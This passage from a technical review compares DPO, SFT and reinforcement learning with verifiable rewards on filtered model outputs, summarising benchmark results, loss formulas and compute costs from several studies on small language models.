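Comparisons of displacement across model sizes conflict. In Razin and colleagues' refusal experiment, the refusal rate fell 41 points for the 8-billion-parameter model and 26 for the 2-billion-parameter model. Mouiche and Bahi found the reverse on one dataset, where the log-probability of chosen responses fell by 11.9 with Pythia 410M and 6.2 with Qwen1.5 7B. But it fell by only 0.06 with LLaMA 7B, which is the same size as the Qwen model. The model family and the data appear to matter at least as much as size.

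The evidence on style also suggests that model size is not the explanation. Gemma 4 E2B, the smallest of Yamamoto and Kawahara's models, lost the least from ordinary DPO, apparently because it could answer fewer questions correctly, so more of its rejected answers were actually wrong. A small model that could already answer most of the questions correctly would not have this protection.

It is an assumption that wrong labels and faults that a check ignores harm small models more than large ones. None of these studies varied both the share of wrong labels and the size of the model. As for ignored faults, Zhang blames the emoji loops on the 8-billion-parameter model's limited capacity, but neither project trained a larger model on the same data. Small models may still have these problems more often, if only because they generate more of the faulty text that ends up in their own training pairs.

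## DPO compared with other training on the same filtered outputs

The outputs that pass a filter can be used directly as a dataset for SFT. The failing outputs are worth using only if DPO on pairs gives a clearly better model than SFT on the passing outputs alone, because pairs take more work. The developer has to sample until each prompt has both kinds of response, confirm that the rejected ones are really faulty, choose the pairs and set beta. Reinforcement learning also trains on failures, but it applies the checks to new responses throughout training.

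### What a fair comparison holds constant

The four main options are SFT on the passing outputs, DPO without SFT, SFT followed by DPO, and reinforcement learning with the checks as the reward. If a larger model wrote the outputs, SFT on them is a form of distillation. A fair comparison uses the same starting model, prompts, candidates and checks for every method, and tunes the learning rate separately for each.

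Few studies do all of this. TrueBrief came fairly close because it used the same reference summaries for SFT and DPO. DPO's lead over SFT disappeared as the models got larger. Comparisons on unfiltered data can mislead. For example, SFT on a weaker model's answers made Tülu 3 8B worse at arithmetic, but a filter would have removed many of the wrong answers.

The SFT stage also affects how much DPO can add. *Implicit Reward as the Bridge* (2025) reports that lowering the SFT learning rate raised scores after preference training by five to six points for Llama 3 8B and a Mistral model, with the preference training settings unchanged. A badly tuned SFT stage can therefore make DPO look less useful than it is.

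The rejected responses may matter most on unfamiliar prompts. *Understanding Negative Learning in Large Language Model Fine-tuning* (2025) splits the DPO loss into a part that raises the probability of the chosen response and a part that lowers the probability of the rejected one. In one experiment, the second part had no clear influence on the model's final behaviour for prompts similar to the training data, but it influenced behaviour on other prompts late in training. This effect might help DPO generalise better than SFT.

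### When DPO is nearly the same as SFT

Feng and Yang (2026), in *An Empirical Study of SFT-DPO Interaction and Parameterization in Small Language Models*, trained GPT-2, a 124-million-parameter model, to decide whether two Quora questions mean the same thing. They had about 283,000 labelled training examples. For DPO, the chosen response was the correct label and the rejected response was the incorrect one.

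| Training | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| SFT only | 89.87% |
| DPO only | 89.46% |
| 3 passes of SFT, then DPO | 89.77% |
| 9 passes of SFT, then DPO | 90.05% |

Adding DPO to the best SFT model gained 0.18 points, or about 73 of the 40,430 test questions. Feng and Yang ran each method once and used the same questions to pick the best checkpoint, so this difference could easily be due to chance.

The task itself explains why the scores are so close. With only two possible answers, raising the probability of one must lower the other. Let $p$ be the probability of the correct label, and let $z = \log\frac{p}{1-p}$. The two losses are then

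$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{SFT}} = -\log p = -\log\sigma(z), \qquad \mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{DPO}} = -\log\sigma\big(\beta\,(z - z_{\mathrm{ref}})\big)$$

where $z_{\mathrm{ref}}$ is the reference model's value of $z$. Both losses fall as $z$ rises and depend on nothing else that the model computes, so for each example they push the model in the same direction. Only the strength of the push differs. The formula that Feng and Yang print leaves out the reference model, which sets $z_{\mathrm{ref}}$ to zero, and with beta at 1 it would be exactly the SFT loss. They used 0.2.

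If a small model only has to answer "approve" or "reject", preference pairs contain no information that the correct labels lack. This doesn't hold for longer responses, because a wrong summary is one of a vast number of alternatives to a right one.

The amount of training data and the choice between full fine-tuning and LoRA mattered more than DPO. Feng and Yang compared full fine-tuning, which updates every weight, with LoRA, which freezes the original weights and trains small matrices added to them. LoRA scored 87.70% after SFT and 88.48% after DPO, which was 2.2 and 1.6 points below full fine-tuning. LoRA saved memory but did not shorten training on their hardware. Cutting the training data to a tenth lowered accuracy by about five points.

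They also trained GPT-2 to continue Shakespeare's sonnets from the first three lines. Shakespeare's own continuation was the chosen response, and GPT-2 wrote the rejected ones. The filter used chrF, which measures overlap between character sequences on a scale from 0 to 100, and kept continuations that scored between 60 and 90 against the original. This removed garbled text and near copies.

| Pairs | Source of the prompts | chrF after DPO | Gain over SFT |
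|---|---|---|---|
| 97 | Sonnets already used for SFT | 41.94 | 0.19 |
| 65 | Sonnets not used for SFT | 41.74 | 0.28 |
| 325 | The same unused sonnets, up to five rejected responses each | 41.46 | 0 |

The SFT model's score had a standard deviation of 0.28 across random sampling seeds, so none of these gains is convincing. With 325 pairs, the best checkpoint was from before DPO. Adding more rejected responses to the same prompts did not help here, as with TrueBrief's summaries.

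### Learning from incorrect solutions

A stronger test of the rejected responses is to compare them with more of the student's own correct responses. Setlur, Garg and colleagues (2024) made this comparison in *RL on Incorrect Synthetic Data Scales the Efficiency of LLM Math Reasoning*, using two 7-billion-parameter models, DeepSeek-Math and Llama 2. They ran SFT on new mathematics problems and solutions written by GPT-4 and Gemini 1.5 Pro. They then sampled 100 solutions per problem from the resulting model and kept up to four that reached the right answer.

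SFT on the model's own correct solutions worked as well as SFT on twice as many problems with the larger models' solutions. Even with one solution per problem, the model's own solutions beat the larger models' by more than a point, so the benefit didn't come only from having several solutions per problem. The untrained model already assigned a higher probability to its own kind of solution, which probably made these solutions easier to learn from without memorising them.

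SFT on solutions with correct final answers also taught the model some wrong or irrelevant steps, because the filter checked only the final answer. As the researchers added more solutions to the same problems, accuracy levelled off, and on GSM8K it eventually fell.

Ordinary DPO on pairs of correct solutions and the student's incorrect ones did not improve on SFT, even after the researchers tuned beta. Results improved when they cut each rejected solution off at the step where it went wrong, so that DPO no longer penalised everything after the mistake. To find this step, they sampled continuations from each step, estimated how often the student could still reach the right answer, and chose the step where this chance was lowest.

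With these pairs, DPO matched SFT trained on eight times as many problems. The gain in accuracy is less than eightfold. In the curves Setlur and colleagues fitted, the error rate after SFT is roughly proportional to $D^{-0.15}$ on GSM8K and $D^{-0.05}$ on MATH, where $D$ is the number of problems. Eight times the data therefore cuts errors by about 27% on GSM8K and 10% on MATH.

Later results for ordinary pairs are less discouraging. Xu and colleagues improved both of their models by training on pairs of sampled solutions, but they didn't compare this with SFT on the correct solutions alone.

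### Hard negatives for a model with 1.5 billion parameters

Another way to get more from incorrect solutions is to select nearly convincing ones, called hard negatives. Lu, Zhu and Yu (2025), in *Hard Negative Sample–Augmented DPO Post-Training for Small Language Models*, built a program that compares each solution with a reference solution and scores six kinds of error. The weighted total, called wrongness, gives 25% of the weight to the final answer, 20% to logical consistency, and the rest to formula errors and the content, completeness and order of the steps.

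In one example, a customer buys four notebooks at $3 each with a 10% discount and pays with a $20 bill. The rejected solution correctly calculates the discounted price as $10.80 but subtracts the undiscounted $12 from $20. The final answer is wrong and the last two steps contradict each other, but the other scores are low, so the solution's wrongness is about 0.37.

Lu and colleagues started with about 600,000 solutions, mostly from the dataset of a 7-billion-parameter reasoning model. They dropped garbled, trivially correct and hopeless solutions, and required the rejected solution in each pair to have a wrongness score between 0.3 and 0.7. This left about 10,000 pairs, and the loss gave more weight to those with worse errors or less certain answers. They compared training on these pairs with training on random pairs of correct and incorrect solutions, using three versions of Qwen2.5 1.5B.

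| Starting model | Benchmark | Before DPO | Random pairs | Hard negatives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| General chat model | MATH | 55.3 | 54.5 | 57.2 |
| | GSM8K | 71.9 | 72.6 | 74.2 |
| The same model after SFT on mathematics | MATH | 65.2 | 64.1 | 67.1 |
| | GSM8K | 76.3 | 77.1 | 80.1 |
| Qwen's own mathematics model | MATH | 76.2 | 75.3 | 77.7 |
| | GSM8K | 83.4 | 84.0 | 86.2 |

For all three models, random pairs lowered the MATH score by about a point, while hard negatives raised it by 1.5 to 1.9 points. The scores are averages over three to five runs. Lu and colleagues suggest that a right answer is a less reliable sign of good reasoning on MATH, whose problems are longer and more varied.

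The experiment doesn't show how much of the gain comes from the hard negatives, because the selection and the weighting changed together. It also didn't include SFT on the chosen solutions from the selected pairs. SFT on mathematics had already raised the chat model's MATH score by 9.9 points, far more than DPO added.

### Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards

Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) trains the student to raise its score on the checks. In the common version, called GRPO, the student writes a group of responses to each prompt, and the checks score them. The algorithm subtracts the group's average from each score and divides by the standard deviation, then makes responses with positive results more likely and those with negative results less likely. If four of 16 responses pass, each pass gets 1.73 and each failure gets −0.58. If all pass or all fail,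 every result is zero and the student learns nothing from the prompt, which would also yield no preference pair. The student writes new responses after each update, so the training data changes as the student does.

*VERIF* (Peng, Qi and colleagues, 2025) combines code checks with an LLM judge and uses the average of their two verdicts as the reward. Code checks length, format and keywords, while the reasoning model QwQ-32B judges constraints such as style and content. For training, the researchers prepared about 22,000 prompts, with an average of 6.2 constraints each, but no responses.

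One experiment started from the SFT version of Tülu 3 8B and compared the trained model with the finished Tülu 3, which had gone through DPO on about 271,000 pairs and then reinforcement learning with rules.

| Model | IFEval | FollowBench | AlpacaEval | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tülu 3 after SFT | 68.4 | 62.0 | 7.9 | 78.8 |
| With VerIF added | 84.5 | 68.6 | 22.0 | 83.4 |
| Finished Tülu 3 | 79.7 | 70.3 | 39.9 | 88.4 |

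VerIF gave the best IFEval score with far fewer prompts, but the finished Tülu 3 scored higher on the other three benchmarks. Tülu 3's training covered a wider range of tasks, so this is a comparison of whole training recipes.

Both kinds of check contributed. The IFEval score was 74.7 with code checks alone and 81.7 with the judge checking every constraint. The lower score is surprising because code can test every constraint in IFEval, but about 78% of the training constraints needed a judge, so the code-only run left most of them unchecked.

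Rewarding only the constraints that code can check can also harm the rest of the answer. In *Generalizing Verifiable Instruction Following*, Pyatkin, Malik and colleagues (2025) applied GRPO with code checks to the DPO-trained version of Tülu 3 8B. Its score rose from 81.1 to 92.2 on IFEval and from 25.5 to 44.6 on 58 new kinds of constraint, but its AlpacaEval win rate fell from 33.5 to 21.3. If a user asks for a tiramisu recipe that never repeats a word, a model trained this way tends to prioritize following that rule over giving a good recipe. The researchers suggest adding a reward for general quality.

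The same study shows that a strict filter can leave few chosen responses for DPO. On prompts with up to five constraints, only 6% of Llama 3 8B's responses met every constraint. The rate was 26% for the best of the five models tested, which has 72 billion parameters.

### SFT, DPO and reinforcement learning side by side

In *Do Post-Training Algorithms Actually Differ?*, Li (2026) trained Qwen2.5 models of four sizes on school arithmetic with the same software. The table gives their GSM8K scores, and the reinforcement learning column shows the best of three versions of GRPO.

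| Size | Before | SFT | DPO | Reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5B | 19.6 | 34.0 | 34.0 | 32.5 |
| 1.5B | 31.2 | 54.4 | 49.1 | 58.0 |
| 3B | 10.7 | 18.4 | 14.4 | – |
| 7B | 75.8 | 76.4 | 83.9 | – |

SFT did at least as well as DPO in models of up to 3 billion parameters, but DPO did much better than SFT at 7 billion. This is the opposite of the trend in TrueBrief.

The difference in training data may explain Li's result better than the difference in methods. SFT used the benchmark's reference solutions, while DPO used pairs of the model's own solutions. A 7B model that already solves three quarters of the problems may have little to learn from the reference solutions. Setlur and colleagues also found that a model learns more from its own solutions. Li did not test SFT on the model's own correct solutions.

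Formatting also affects these scores. When the test accepted answers in any format, the 3B model scored 62.9 before training but about 44 after SFT and about 43 after DPO. At 7B, this lenient scoring cuts DPO's lead over SFT from 7.4 points to 4.7.

Li also tried 19 variants of DPO on the 1.5B model, with five runs each. None was significantly better than the original after correction for the number of comparisons. DPO-Positive scored 53.6 against the original's 49.8, which is suggestive but not conclusive.

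*Overlap, Unique and Conflict* (Hossain and Karmaker, 2026) used the same filtered outputs for SFT, DPO, and reinforcement learning. The task is to read two texts on one subject and list the statements that the texts share, those that conflict, and those found in only one text. Two large models proposed the shared and conflicting statements, and three models voted on each. The resulting lists were the targets for SFT, the chosen responses for DPO, and the standard for scoring responses in reinforcement learning. The rejected lists for DPO came from a 1-billion-parameter model or contained planted errors.

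These are average F1 scores over the four kinds of list, so both missed and wrongly listed statements lower them:

| Student | Prompting only | SFT | DPO | Reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 0.6B | 6.5 | 59.6 | 10.0 | 41.8 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 22.7 | 63.4 | 31.1 | 48.1 |
| Qwen3 8B | 47.9 | 67.9 | 49.5 | 61.8 |

SFT outperformed DPO by a wide margin, and on conflicting statements two of these three models did worse after DPO than with prompting alone. With the 8B model, SFT achieved most of its gain using a quarter of the data.

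This is strong evidence against skipping SFT when the student can't yet do the task. DPO can widen the margin between two lists without making the student likely to write the better one. The lists in a pair also differed in only a few items, so most of the text gave DPO nothing to learn from. DPO's low learning rate may have held it back, since SFT's was 40 times higher, but reinforcement learning did much better at the same low rate. Hossain and Karmaker didn't test DPO after SFT.

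DPO did best in a study of a problem closer to hallucination. Gupta and Gupta (2026), in *Context-Grounding Gains Are Mediated by Pre-existing Machinery*, tested whether models follow a supplied text when it contradicts what they have memorised. Before training, Qwen2.5 1.5B followed the text in 56% of the cases where the model clearly gave either the text's answer or the memorised one. SFT on conflicting texts raised this to 62% and DPO to 65%. Five versions of GRPO gave results between 56% and 60%.

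On questions like those in its training pairs, DPO raised the rate from 59% to 96% for the 1.5B model and from 45% to 97% for the 7B model. The task suits preference pairs because there is one specific wrong answer to avoid, the memorised one. However, DPO had the advantage of more training, with three passes over 4,500 pairs against SFT's two passes over 1,500 examples, and most GRPO versions rewarded accuracy on ordinary questions instead of agreement with a conflicting text. DPO also lowered some models' scores on ordinary questions, by about 0.1 on a scale from 0 to 1 for Llama 3.2 3B.

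When DPO and reinforcement learning use the same checks on writing constraints, their scores can be close. *Policy Optimization With Multiple Verifiers via Pareto Rankings* (2026) compared GRPO with a form of DPO that ranks responses by several checks. This form of DPO trailed GRPO by about 1 to 2.5 points in some settings and scored highest of all the methods in others.

### Compute, engineering and stability

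DPO takes roughly 2.7 times as much computation per preference pair as SFT takes per response. A forward pass computes probabilities, and a backward pass computes the gradient, which takes roughly twice as much work. SFT runs both passes on one response, which equals the work of three forward passes. DPO runs both on two responses and also runs the reference model forward on each, which equals eight. Storing the reference model's log-probabilities lowers the ratio to about two when training makes many passes over the data.

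The studies report these training times in GPU-hours:

| Study | Model size | SFT | DPO | Reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Li | 1.5B | 0.23 | 0.33 | 2.8 |
| Li | 7B | 5.5 | 6.0 | – |
| Lu and colleagues | 1.5B | 6 | 4 | – |
| Hossain and Karmaker | 0.6B to 8B | 11 | 33 | 160 to 320 |
| Pyatkin and colleagues | 7B to 8B | – | – | about 190 |

Only figures in the same row are comparable, and in Lu and colleagues' row, SFT used 395,000 examples and DPO only about 10,000 pairs. The table also understates the time SFT and DPO need, because it leaves out generating and checking their data, which reinforcement learning does during training. Lu and colleagues' program took about 0.6 seconds to check each solution, so checking all 600,000 would take about 100 hours of processor time.

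DPO's main engineering advantage is that it separates generation, checking and training. A developer can read the pairs before training and reuse them to try another beta or another student. In reinforcement learning, a slow check delays every step. When Peng and colleagues used QwQ-32B as the judge on eight GPUs, judging a batch of 512 responses took about 180 seconds, or 80% of each step. They then trained a 7-billion-parameter judge that needed one GPU and 120 seconds, but the student trained with it scored 80.0 on IFEval, compared with 84.5 with QwQ-32B. Online DPO, as in AutoIF, also has to run its checks during training.

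Reinforcement learning is also more sensitive than DPO to the details of the algorithm. In Li's experiments with the 1.5B model, the three versions of GRPO scored 58.0, 39.6 and 5.2, although the last two figures come from earlier in training. The 20 versions of DPO, including the original, scored between 38 and 54.

Ordinary DPO can vary between runs as well. Two runs of the 3B model that differed only in their random seed scored 16.5 and 12.4, so a single comparison with SFT could have shown a near tie or a clear loss. Li discovered this variation only after fixing a bug that had given every run the same data order. Before the fix, most repeated runs had produced identical scores, which made training look stable.
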